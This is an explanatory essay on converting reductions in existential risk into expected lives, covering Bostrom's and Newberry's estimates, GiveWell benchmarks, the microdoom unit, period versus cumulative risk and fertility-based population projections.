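# Converting reductions in existential risk into expected lives, and estimating the impact of a safety career

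## What the calculation does and where it came from

Existential risk is the probability that humanity goes extinct or suffers a permanent, drastic loss of its potential. To value a reduction in this risk, some philosophers, grantmakers and researchers estimate how much a project would lower the probability of catastrophe, multiply that by the number of lives at stake, and compare the result with what the same money or working years could achieve elsewhere. The lives at stake usually include people who do not exist yet. There may be a great many of them, so a very small reduction in risk can come out as more valuable than a large, well-proven charitable programme.

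Extinction risk, the probability that no humans or descendants of humans survive, is narrower than existential risk. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) uses a figure of one in a million for extinction by asteroid impact this century. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates existential risk from all causes this century at about one in six. His estimate includes futures in which people survive, for instance under advanced AI systems that have left humanity's prospects close to worthless.

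Published calculations often treat every existential catastrophe as an extinction. Thorstad (2023) does so in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, partly because many of the estimates he criticises do. This simplifies the count, since the number of lives after an extinction is zero.

### Expected value and the basic formula

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. The buyer gets either £300 or nothing, but £3 is roughly what each ticket would bring in on average if somebody bought many thousands of them.

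Lives can take the place of pounds. A 1% chance of saving 300 people counts as three expected lives, and the calculation for existential risk has the same form:

**expected lives gained = absolute fall in the probability of catastrophe × lives that depend on avoiding it**

The best-known worked example comes from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad reconstructs. It assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that one billion people live here at any time for the next billion years. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. If an action lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), it is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million.

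Bostrom called these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Thorstad disputes the label, arguing mainly that surviving one century's dangers does not ensure survival through the next ten million centuries.

The hundred million lives are an expected value. Whoever brings about that reduction has a 99.999999% chance of making no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. All of the expected value comes from the remaining one-in-a-hundred-million chance that the action saves the entire future. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in either one produces a tenfold error in the answer.

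The second input, the number of future lives, can also mean two different things. Greaves and colleagues assume ten billion people per century, which gives 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years, ten times Bostrom's 10¹⁶. But they give humanity only a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, so they use 10¹⁴ expected lives, or 100 trillion. Their figure is already discounted for the chance that humanity won't last, whereas Bostrom's counts the lives in a future that lasts the full billion years. Anyone who combines a population figure from one paper with a risk reduction from another has to check whether the population figure includes this discount.

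### From *Astronomical Waste* to a price per life

Bostrom had named the category a decade earlier in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which sorted risks by how widely they reach and whether the victims can recover. A risk is terminal if they cannot, as with death for one person or genocide for a people. He called risks that are both global and terminal "existential".

A year later, Bostrom (2003) moved from naming such risks to weighing them. His paper, *Astronomical Waste*, at first appears to argue for haste. An advanced civilisation could support enormous numbers of people around other stars, so every second of delay in getting there loses more than ten trillion potential lives, on his most cautious count. On that reasoning, a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total wellbeing, ought to speed up technology as much as possible.

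Bostrom then reversed the conclusion by comparing two timescales. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing anyone does today is likely to shift the date of space settlement by more than years or decades. If the future lasts one billion years, settling space ten years late loses one part in a hundred million of it. Reducing the chance of ever settling space by one percentage point loses one part in a hundred, as much as a delay of ten million years. Since the real timescale is longer than a billion years, Bostrom judged one percentage point of risk reduction to be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". On his assumptions, improving safety is therefore far more valuable than speeding up settlement. His most important assumptions are that wellbeing adds up across people and that a life does not count for less because it comes later, though he thought the conclusion would still hold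 if both were relaxed somewhat.

The 2003 paper ranks two goals but includes no costs, so a reader with a fixed sum to spend could not use it to pick a project. The 2013 example used an Earth-bound population, which removed the dependence on space travel. Other writers supplied the costs. Greaves and colleagues use Jason Matheny's 2007 estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying that absolute reduction of one in two million by 100 trillion expected lives gives 50 million expected lives, at $400 each.

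This deflection system halves the risk, which is a relative reduction (a share of the original risk), and lowers it by one in two million, which is an absolute reduction (the old probability minus the new one). The relative figure sounds large and the absolute figure tiny, though both describe the same effect. Similarly, a fall from 20% to 18% is a relative reduction of 10% and an absolute reduction of 2 percentage points. The formula uses only the absolute reduction, which authors do not always state.

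A biosecurity model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which Thorstad examines at length, has this difficulty. They assume that spending $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe, whatever that risk is now. But their estimates of the present risk range from 1.6 in a million to 2 in a hundred per century. The absolute reduction therefore ranges from 1.6 in a hundred million to 2 in ten thousand, a more than ten-thousandfold difference that doesn't yet include any uncertainty about the number of future people.

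The choice of population figure can distort the result just as much. Thornley's *Summary* of a longer paper by Greaves and MacAskill covers a smaller asteroid project, which would spend $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid more than 10 kilometres across and lower the chance of extinction over the next hundred years by one in 300 billion. With an expected future population of 10²⁴, a figure that allows for space settlement or digital minds, this saves about 300,000 lives for every $100. With the Earth-bound figure of 10¹⁴, the whole project saves about 330 lives at $3.6 million each, and the money would do far more good if spent on malaria nets.

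### The longer chain for a career

A person choosing a career in AI safety or biosecurity cannot start from the basic formula, because nobody can tell them directly how much their own work would lower the probability of catastrophe. They have to build that number out of several others. The chain has five links:

1. **The person's work.** This link takes the number of years they would spend in the field and their productivity relative to the people already there.
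2. **The change in the field's output.** Here the inputs are the size of the field, how quickly extra people become less useful, and what would happen to the job if this person did not take it.
3. **The change in risk.** This takes an estimate of how far the field's output lowers the probability of catastrophe, in absolute terms.
4. **The lives.** The input is the number of lives that depend on avoiding the catastrophe.
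5. **The comparison with a donation.** This takes a cost per life for the best alternative use of money, and the amount the person could have given away by doing something else.

The second link is the easiest to get wrong without noticing, as an example about money shows. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or 10⁻⁵. Multiplying that by 10¹⁴ lives gives a billion lives, or one for each pound. They conclude that a £10,000 donation can do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The calculation is right if every pound in the billion reduces the risk by the same amount. If the early grants go to the best projects and the later ones to whatever is left, a late donation saves much less than one life per pound.

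The average impact of a programme is its total effect divided by the total contributed. The marginal impact is what one more contribution adds. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical distribution of malaria nets in Nigeria. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average over the whole $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000 per life, so the average overstates their impact.

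Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. In an example from GiveWell, a donor gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund in full anyway. GiveWell then spends the $50 it saved on malaria nets, so the donor has paid for vitamin A, but the counterfactual impact is $50 worth of nets. Similarly, if an organisation would otherwise have hired a nearly equal candidate, the person who takes the job adds only the difference between what the two would achieve in it, plus whatever the other candidate does instead.

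An example with invented figures shows how the steps fit together. Suppose 1,000 people working in a field collectively lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point over their careers. The average contribution is then 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. If the next person to join adds a fifth of the average, because others have already taken up the most useful work, their contribution is one in 500,000. If the runner-up for the job would have achieved three-quarters as much, the counterfactual reduction is one in two million, a twentieth of the average. The career is then worth 4,000 lives in expectation if only the eight billion people now alive count, or 50 million with 100 trillion future people.

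### The usual benchmark

For the last link, writers on existential risk generally turn to GiveWell, because it publishes a cost per life saved for programmes with strong evidence behind them. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* page, which it last updated in September 2025, lists four:

| Programme | Average cost per life saved, 2022–2024 grants |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 |
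| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 |

GiveWell rounds these figures up to the nearest $500 because it does not believe its models are precise enough to distinguish programmes that differ by a few hundred dollars. A net costs about $6 to deliver. At $5,500 per life, preventing one death therefore takes roughly 900 nets, because most of the children who sleep under them would have survived without one. Costs also vary within a single programme. For two malaria medicine grants in March 2024, the estimated cost per life saved was about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

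GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year and estimates that the programmes it supported will save 86,000 lives. These figures don't give a reliable, more recent cost per life saved, although dividing the first by the second gives almost exactly $5,000. The $427 million covers all the grants, while the 86,000 covers only those whose main purpose was to reduce deaths.

Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, provides a better cross-check. In 2026 it set its minimum standard for health grants at one year of healthy life per $100. At that rate, $5,000 buys fifty healthy years, about what one would expect from saving a small child. Thorstad also uses $100 per year of life as his benchmark.

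The benchmark will probably rise. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation Good Ventures would bring their support for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. Reid acknowledged that more funding makes the marginal grant less effective. GiveWell also expects its grants to become less cost-effective as it funds the best opportunities.

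A modest rise would hardly matter to most comparisons with existential risk work, because the estimates for that work are much more uncertain. At $5,000 per life, the invented career above is equivalent to donating $20 million if only people now alive count. If 100 trillion future people count, it is equivalent to donating $250 billion, more than fifty times the three-year commitment that Reid announced.

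## Units for small reductions in existential risk

The hypothetical career in the last section lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in two million. Numbers this small are hard to compare, especially when one author writes 10⁻⁸, another 0.001 percentage points, and a third one in 300 billion. People who work with them have settled on a few named units.

The smallest unit is the microdoom, an absolute reduction of one in a million in the probability of existential catastrophe. ("Doom" is AI safety slang for such a catastrophe.) The hypothetical career averts half a microdoom. A hundred microdooms make a basis point, a unit bankers use for small changes in interest rates, and a hundred basis points make a percentage point. Some grantmakers also speak of a "world saved", which is a reduction in the probability of catastrophe from 100% to zero.

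| Unit | Fall in probability | In microdooms | Expected present lives | Value at $5,000 per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microdoom | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 8,000 | $40 million |
| Basis point | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 800,000 | $4 billion |
| Percentage point | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 80 million | $400 billion |
| World saved | 1 | 1,000,000 | 8 billion | $40 trillion |

The lives column is each probability multiplied by the eight billion people now alive, and the last column is those lives multiplied by the $5,000 benchmark. A donor would therefore have to spend $40 million on malaria nets and similar programmes to save as many people as averting one microdoom does in expectation. Averting a microdoom may actually cost more or less than that. If only present people count, a project that does it for $10 million is four times as cost-effective as the nets, and one that needs $400 million is a tenth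 as cost-effective.

The figure of 8,000 lives fits best when the catastrophe is extinction and would come soon. If it came in eighty years, most of today's adults would already have died of other causes. A permanent global dictatorship could ruin humanity's prospects while killing comparatively few people.

Averting one microdoom also saves, in expectation, a millionth of the future that the catastrophe would destroy. If our descendants would settle the whole Milky Way and go no further, and the galaxy has roughly 300 billion star systems, that is about 300,000 star systems.

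The world saved is mainly useful as a unit for quoting costs. A cost of $1 trillion per world saved is the same as $100 million per basis point or $1 million per microdoom. Reducing risk by a whole unit would be possible only if catastrophe were otherwise certain. If existential risk is 20%, removing all of it counts as 0.2 worlds saved.

### Why count probability instead of lives

If one grantmaker expects 10²⁰ future people and another expects 10⁴⁰, a microdoom is worth 10¹⁴ lives to the first and 10³⁴ to the second. If they score projects in lives, their scores for each project will differ by a factor of 10²⁰, even when they agree completely about what the project would do.

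If the two grantmakers compare projects that cost the same, one averting three microdooms and the other averting one, both will think the first is three times as good. The number of future people multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. They can debate whether the first project really averts three microdooms without settling whether people will ever live in other galaxies.

The size of the future cancels out only when both projects reduce existential risk. Anyone choosing between one of them and malaria nets still needs to estimate it, as with the smaller asteroid project in the last section.

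The unit also excludes projects that would improve the future without reducing the probability of catastrophe. A reform that doubled the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, but did not change that probability, would avert no microdooms.

### Period risk and cumulative risk

A harder problem for the microdoom is specifying the period it covers. Humanity could survive this century but not the next, so a probability of catastrophe must specify a length of time. Period risk is the probability of catastrophe within one period, usually a century. Cumulative risk is the probability of catastrophe at any point in the whole future under consideration.

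If the period risk r_P is the same in every century, humanity gets through any one century with probability 1 − r_P, and through N of them in a row with probability (1 − r_P)ᴺ. The cumulative risk r_C is whatever remains:

**r_C = 1 − (1 − r_P)ᴺ**

With a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the cumulative risk is 89%. Even a 1% risk per century compounds to 10% over ten centuries and 63% over a hundred. If the risk changes from one century to the next, the chance of surviving them all is the product of each century's survival probability.

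Strictly, a microdoom is a reduction in total risk, meaning cumulative risk over humanity's whole future. Most projects act on the risk in the next few decades. To get from one to the other, write the chance of surviving the whole future as the chance of surviving this century times the chance of surviving all the later ones. It follows that:

**fall in total risk = fall in this century's risk × probability of surviving every later century**

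Here the two grantmakers can disagree again, even if they agree about everything a project does. Suppose both think it would cut this century's risk from 20% to 19.99%, a fall of 100 microdooms. The first believes that the danger will end with the century, so total risk also falls by 100 microdooms. The second expects a 20% risk in each of the following 21 centuries as well. The chance of surviving all of those is about 0.9%, so on this view total risk falls by about one microdoom, a hundredth of the first grantmaker's estimate.

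The extra time needed to produce a gap this large depends on how severe the danger is. At a risk of 1% per century, the danger would have to last about 460 centuries longer.

Quoting only the fall in this century's risk works for comparing projects that act on this century alone, but not for projects whose effects last. Both grantmakers would then report 100 microdooms for the original project, and the later risks would cancel when comparing such projects, just as the population did. But suppose a rival project would lower the risk by only 10 microdooms this century, and would do the same in every later century for as long as the danger continues. The first grantmaker still scores the rival at 10 and prefers the original, at 100. The second scores the rival at about two microdooms of total risk and the original at about one, and so prefers the rival.

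The expected size of the future also depends on how long the danger lasts. Anyone who expects 10⁴⁰ people must think humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting long enough to produce them. Thorstad makes a similar point about Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity model, which estimates the risk and the number of lives at stake separately. Riskier futures hold fewer expected lives, so he argues the two have to be modelled together.

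The distinction between total risk and this century's risk matters when someone converts microdooms back into lives. A fall in total risk already accounts for later dangers, so it should be multiplied by the number of lives in a future that runs its full course. A fall in this century's risk doesn't, so it should be multiplied by the number of lives expected if humanity survives this century. Multiplying a fall in total risk by that expected number counts the later dangers twice, while multiplying a fall in this century's risk by the number of lives in a full-length future leaves them out.

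### Four meanings of "a 1% reduction"

A reduction in existential risk can be absolute or relative, and it can apply to one period or to the total, so a claim that a programme would "reduce existential risk by 1%" has at least four meanings. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next ten centuries and zero afterwards, so that the total risk is 89.3%, and suppose the programme affects only the present century.

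| Meaning of "1%" | Change | Fall in this century's risk (microdooms) | Fall in total risk (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, this century | 20% to 19% | 10,000 | 1,340 |
| Relative, this century | 20% to 19.8% | 2,000 | 270 |
| Absolute, total | 89.3% to 88.3% | 74,500 | 10,000 |
| Relative, total | 89.3% to 88.4% | 66,500 | 8,900 |

The largest effect on total risk is 37 times the smallest. The last two rows are also far more ambitious than they look. To cut total risk by one percentage point by working on this century alone, the programme would have to reduce this century's risk from 20% to about 12.5%.

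Thorstad points out that a percentage reduction in risk is 1/r times larger when read as absolute rather than relative, where r is the starting risk. If the starting risk is 20%, the absolute reading is five times larger, a small difference next to the other uncertainties. For an asteroid impact with a probability of one in a million, it is a million times larger, and an absolute reduction of 1% would be impossible.

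The total reduction also depends on how long the improvement lasts. If the programme cut the risk by 1% in each of the ten centuries, from 20% to 19.8%, total risk would fall by about 2,700 microdooms, ten times as much as if it affected this century alone. Thorstad reads Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1% as a lasting reduction of this kind, and he doubts that anything people do now could have such an effect on distant centuries.

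### What a complete figure has to specify

The first step is to specify the catastrophe. Usage varies, so *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) surveys the possible definitions and argues for one. According to Coefficient Giving, some professionals who work on these risks reserve "existential risk" for events that would lead directly to extinction or have other obvious long-term consequences, and use "global catastrophic risk" for events that kill a large share of the world's population but leave survivors. When it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving used "global catastrophic risk" more broadly, for anything bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction.

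The value of averting a basis point of risk depends on the kind of risk. Even within existential risk, people can disagree about how large a loss counts as "drastic" under the definition. If losing 60% of humanity's potential qualifies, averting a microdoom of that catastrophe saves six ten-millionths of the future in expectation, while averting a microdoom of extinction saves one millionth.

To interpret a figure, readers also need to know whether the reduction is absolute or relative, whether it applies to one period or to the total, and what horizon it covers. In the last section, Matheny's asteroid deflection system averts half a microdoom, counting only extinction by asteroid this century. Bostrom's example involves a hundredth of a microdoom, counting existential catastrophe at any time in the next billion years. The first figure is fifty times larger, but the two aren't directly comparable.

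It also helps to know whether the figure describes one hazard or all existential risk together. For example, if an asteroid had a 0.01% chance of hitting Earth this century and killing everyone, deflecting it would remove 100 microdooms of asteroid risk. But if everything else posed an independent 20% risk, total risk for the century would fall by only 80 microdooms, because in a fifth of cases something else would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

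To put a price on risk reduction, a funder or a charity evaluator such as SoGive has to distinguish a basis point of per-century risk from a basis point of cumulative risk. Suppose humanity could last another 800,000 years, or 8,000 centuries, and that the risk stays at Ord's one in six per century without intervention. Eventual catastrophe is then almost certain. Lowering cumulative risk by one basis point would mean giving humanity a one-in-10,000 chance of surviving all 8,000 centuries. This would require cutting the risk in every century to about 0.115%, a reduction of about 1,655 basis points in each century's risk.

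Thorstad applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's billion years. Humanity would need to keep the risk below roughly two in a million per century to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. That is around a hundred thousand times lower than many researchers' estimates for this century. His calculation assumes that the risk is constant. If the danger were confined to this century, reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would be enough to add that 10⁻⁸ chance.

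The relationship between per-century and cumulative basis points is far from linear, so dividing one by 1,655 does not give an exchange rate between them. If the risk starts at one in six per century, cutting it by one basis point in every century leaves the chance of lasting 8,000 centuries at practically zero. If it starts at one basis point per century, the same cut eliminates the risk and raises the chance of survival from 45% to 100%, a gain of about 5,500 cumulative basis points.

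A funder who offers $4 billion per basis point of risk reduction could be paying for very different things. A usable offer would specify an absolute fall of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of human extinction from any cause over the next hundred years, with the risk in later centuries unchanged.

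## How many future lives different settlement scenarios imply

A microdoom is worth 8,000 lives if only people now alive count. Including future people means estimating how many of them there will be, and published figures run from about 20 billion to 10⁵⁸. Most of the large ones come from multiplying two numbers:

**future lives = lives per century × number of centuries**

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) calculates this product for scenarios in which humanity stays on Earth, settles the Solar System, settles the Milky Way, or spreads to other galaxies. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) reprints six of Newberry's rows, which appear below with a last column that divides the future lives by a million.

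| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives | One microdoom, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Earth, digital minds | 10¹⁴ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹² |
| Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10²³ | 10⁷ | 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10³⁴ | 10¹¹ | 10⁴⁵ | 10³⁹ |

The last column takes the durations at face value, with no further discount for later catastrophes.

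### Where the capacities and durations come from

For Earth, Newberry takes the UN's projection of about 11 billion people in 2100 and assumes that the population stays at that level. He counts this as 11 billion lives per century, which implies lifespans of about a hundred years. Published estimates of how many people Earth could support range from two billion to thousands of billions, and almost all exceed four billion, so he regards 11 billion as cautious.

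The duration is a million years, roughly how long earlier human relatives lasted and the low end of the range for mammal species. We can check this against the age of *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years. If natural hazards had a one-in-87,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had only a 10% chance of lasting this long. At one in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the natural risk is probably below one in 87,000 a year, so humanity would last at least another 87,000 years on average if natural hazards were the only threat.

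That evidence leaves out catastrophes that people cause. Newberry still thinks a million years is a cautious estimate, because it could be too low by much more than it could be too high. Present risks, however high, can reduce the expected duration by at most a million years. But if humanity got its risks under control, it might last until Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, and a 1% chance of that adds ten million years to the expected duration. Anyone who expects today's dangers to continue for thousands of years would put that chance below 1%.

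For the Solar System, Newberry scales Earth's population by available energy. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so he multiplies the population by two billion and gets 20 quintillion people (2 × 10¹⁹). Most would live in artificial habitats, which take less energy to build in open space than on a planet. He treats every duration between one million and five billion years as equally likely, which gives an average of 2.5 billion years. The upper limit is when the Sun leaves its stable phase. This gives 5 × 10²⁶ lives, which he rounds to 10²⁷. The even spread of durations is a convenience, but treating each order of magnitude as equally likely instead would lower the average only about fourfold.

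The capacity in the Milky Way row is wrong. Newberry describes it as the Solar System's capacity times the number of stars, which is roughly 10¹¹. That gives 10³⁰ lives per century, but he prints 10²⁵, a figure Greaves and MacAskill repeat. The digital rows also suggest this error. Digital minds raise capacity by a factor of 10⁴ on Earth and in the Solar System but by 10⁹ in the Milky Way. With a biological capacity of 10³⁰, the Milky Way factor would also be 10⁴. The corrected row would give about 10⁴¹ lives.

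Newberry estimates the galaxy's duration by averaging 2.5 billion years and ten trillion years, by which time very few new stars will form. He then halves the result, to 2.5 trillion years, because the vacuum of space may be unstable and eventually collapse. That is 2.5 × 10¹⁰ centuries, but his table uses 10¹¹, which is why he gives 10³⁵ lives in the text and 10³⁶ in the table.

These slips matter less than the assumption that settlers would capture a large share of each star's light. Greaves and MacAskill mention that the galaxy has more than 250 million rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars. If people lived only on 250 million such planets, with ten billion on each, the Milky Way would support 2.5 × 10¹⁸ lives per century, about four million times fewer than the table's figure.

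### What digital minds add

In this literature, digital minds are conscious beings that run on computers. Newberry estimates how many Earth could support by dividing the available power by what one mind would need. About 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet. If 1% of that powered digital minds that each used as much power as a human brain, 12 to 20 watts, Earth could support about 10¹⁴ at once. On these numbers, a biological person takes up around 15 megawatts of sunlight, compared with little more than a kilowatt for a digital mind. The same method gives 10²³ for the Solar System and, multiplied by the number of stars, 10³⁴ for the Milky Way.

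Newberry doesn't present these as firm estimates, and other methods give very different answers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could produce 10³⁵ or more biological lives, or 10⁵⁸ or more digital ones. His digital figure is 10²³ times his biological one, compared with 10⁴ times under Newberry's method.

Greaves and MacAskill add that digital beings would find interstellar travel much easier, so anyone who takes the possibility of such beings seriously should also raise the probability of settling the galaxy. Thorstad leaves digital lives out of his estimates. He thinks it is still open whether they are possible, how likely they are and what they would be worth, and he notes that digital populations may not grow as human ones do. It also isn't clear that digital lives could be counted. A commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment?*,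 a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's figures, suggests that a digital society might be more like a swarm, with no distinct individuals.

### Combining the scenarios

To get an expected number of lives from the table, a person assigns each row a credence, meaning the probability they give it, then multiplies and adds. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure that humanity will never leave Earth and gives the remaining 0.01% to the Milky Way:

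**0.9999 × 10¹⁴ + 0.0001 × 10³⁶ ≈ 10³²**

Practically all of the total comes from an outcome this person thinks almost certainly won't happen. The Earth row contributes one part in 10¹⁸, so doubling or deleting it would not visibly change the total. The median, which the true number is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, is still 10¹⁴.

Greaves and MacAskill use the 0.01% example themselves, along with a milder one in which people never leave Earth. If the expected future is ten billion people per century for a million years, a 50% chance of no future people only halves the total. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for a hundred million years multiplies the original total by about a hundred.

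To test how small a credence in space settlement can reasonably be, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether learning that our descendants will spread across many solar systems would be more surprising than winning the lottery. At a credence of one in a hundred million, roughly the odds of winning a large jackpot, the Milky Way row still contributes 10²⁸ expected lives. But a civilisation scattered over a few thousand stars would count as having spread across many solar systems, while the row requires settlers to fill the whole galaxy and keep it full for trillions of years. A person could give the smaller settlement a probability of 10% and the galaxy-wide one a far lower probability.

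Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of 10²⁴ future lives. They don't calculate it, but assert that any reasonable estimate must be at least that high, and say they don't argue for a larger one because it would make little difference to their case. A one-in-a-thousand credence in the biological Solar System row would produce 10²⁴, as would a one-in-a-trillion credence in the Milky Way row. For readers who dislike relying on speculative scenarios, they offer two lower figures: 10¹⁸, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in the Solar System row, and 10¹⁴, for Earth alone. One microdoom is equivalent to 10¹⁸ lives if the future holds 10²⁴, 10¹² lives if it holds 10¹⁸, and 10⁸ lives if it holds 10¹⁴.

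Newberry's headline estimate of 10³⁰ lives is hard to reconcile with his table. Any credence above one in a million in the Milky Way scenario would push the total past 10³⁰, yet he argues that it would be overconfident to believe humanity will never leave the Solar System. Readers can enter their own credences in an accompanying spreadsheet.

Newberry also gives an example of an extremely conservative reader, who thinks humanity has a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of settling anything larger. This reader expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital minds that are a billion times as efficient as people. Newberry reports 10²⁸ lives for this reader, but the inputs give 10⁻⁴ × 10²⁷, or 10²³, and the digital minds add only a tenth of one percent. His claim that an Earth-bound future holds at least 100 trillion lives does follow from his inputs,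 and it is the one he calls robust.

The Doomsday Argument, which Newberry credits to Brandon Carter, casts doubt on all these totals. About 120 billion people have been born so far. If you should regard yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, you have a 10% chance of being in the first tenth, so there is only a 10% chance that the total will exceed 1.2 trillion. By the same reasoning, the chance that it will exceed 10³⁶ is about one in 10²⁵.

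Newberry replies that philosophers still dispute the argument. Under a rival assumption, you are more likely to exist if more people exist, which exactly cancels the effect. He also points out that the argument's own probabilities imply an infinite expected population. This reply is weaker because the infinity comes from allowing populations of unlimited size. With a ceiling of 10³⁶ lives, the expected total is only about seven trillion.

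### The demographic projection

Thorstad objects that carrying capacity is a limit on population, not a forecast of it. For most of history, populations grew until food ran short, so they stayed close to carrying capacity. Since industrialisation, people who could afford to raise more children have chosen to have fewer.

*With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) estimates how many more people would be born if birth rates settled at levels that are already common. It follows the UN's central projection to 2100 and then has every country converge on the same fertility rate, the average number of children per woman. At 1.66, the US rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. In MacAskill's illustration of the future, where each stick figure stands for ten billion lives, that is three figures, compared with the five million needed to show ten billion people per century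 for 500 million years.

The total is so small because fertility is below the replacement rate of about 2.05 children per woman, which is slightly above two because more boys than girls are born. At 1.66, each generation is 81% as large as the last. The world has about 140 million births a year, or 4.2 billion per thirty-year generation, so total future births, in billions, are 4.2 + 4.2 × 0.81 + 4.2 × 0.81² + …, which approaches about 22 billion. The full projection is somewhat higher because fertility takes decades to fall that far.

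| Long-run fertility rate | Where it was normal in 2023 | Share of all human births still to come | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 14% | 2270 |

Geruso and Spears summarise the range as 20 to 30 billion future births, although 23% of total births would be nearer 35 billion. At 20 to 30 billion, averting one microdoom saves an expected 20,000 to 30,000 future lives, in addition to 8,000 present ones. The Earth row of the first table gives 100 million lives for the same reduction in risk.

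Such a future would also change which disasters matter. A war that kills a tenth of humanity makes little difference to the number of people who ever live if the population always refills the space available. But if the population depends on fertility, the war also prevents about a tenth of future births, because the people it kills have no further descendants. Thorstad cites a chapter by Alexandrie and Eden (2025), *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, for the claim that wars and famines could reduce future lives by between a tenth and a hundredth as much as extinction would.

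The small total depends on fertility never recovering. In *If something can't go on forever, it will stop*, a review of Spears and Geruso's book *After the Spike*, Quiggin (2025) points out that the population falls to zero only if fertility stays below replacement indefinitely. Geruso and Spears agree that there is something silly about projecting the decline down to the last couple. They also modelled recoveries with two co-authors in a *PLOS ONE* paper (Spears, Vyas and colleagues), which found that the size at which the population levels off depends on when fertility starts to rise.

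Even an unlikely recovery could dominate the expected total. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives global fertility a 90% chance of remaining below replacement until 2300. Suppose that in the other 10% of cases the population levels off at one billion and stays there for a million years. That scenario would contain 10¹³ lives and add 10¹² to the expected total, more than thirty times the 30 billion. The projection is a serious challenge to anyone who treats 10¹⁴ as the likely outcome, but it has much less effect on the expected value.

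Another argument from Geruso and Spears does not require fertility to stay low forever. A few centuries of decline might leave so few people that a moderate disaster could cause extinction. The published version of their chapter, *Depopulation and longtermism*, refers to a population of a few hundred million. A smaller world would also have fewer specialists and inventors, and fewer people to share the cost of large projects, so it might never develop the means to settle space. On this argument, depopulation lowers the credence we should give to the larger rows. If it made the Milky Way scenario a hundred times less likely, the 10³² in the earlier example would fall to 10³⁰.

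Demographers disagree about how much harm a decline would do. In a commentary presented in IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?* (2026), Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois also see no evidence that fertility rebounds as societies develop, but argue that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable.

### Could something reverse the decline?

One common reply is that groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually outgrow everyone else, but this requires that their fertility stay high and that enough of their children remain in the group. If women have four children each and half of those children leave, the group stops growing. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*. Geruso and Spears add that high fertility used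 to mean six children per woman and now means about 2.5. They cite an estimate that, in populations averaging fewer than three children per woman, differences between families raise overall fertility by about 4%. That would raise a fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman to 1.73, which is still well below replacement.

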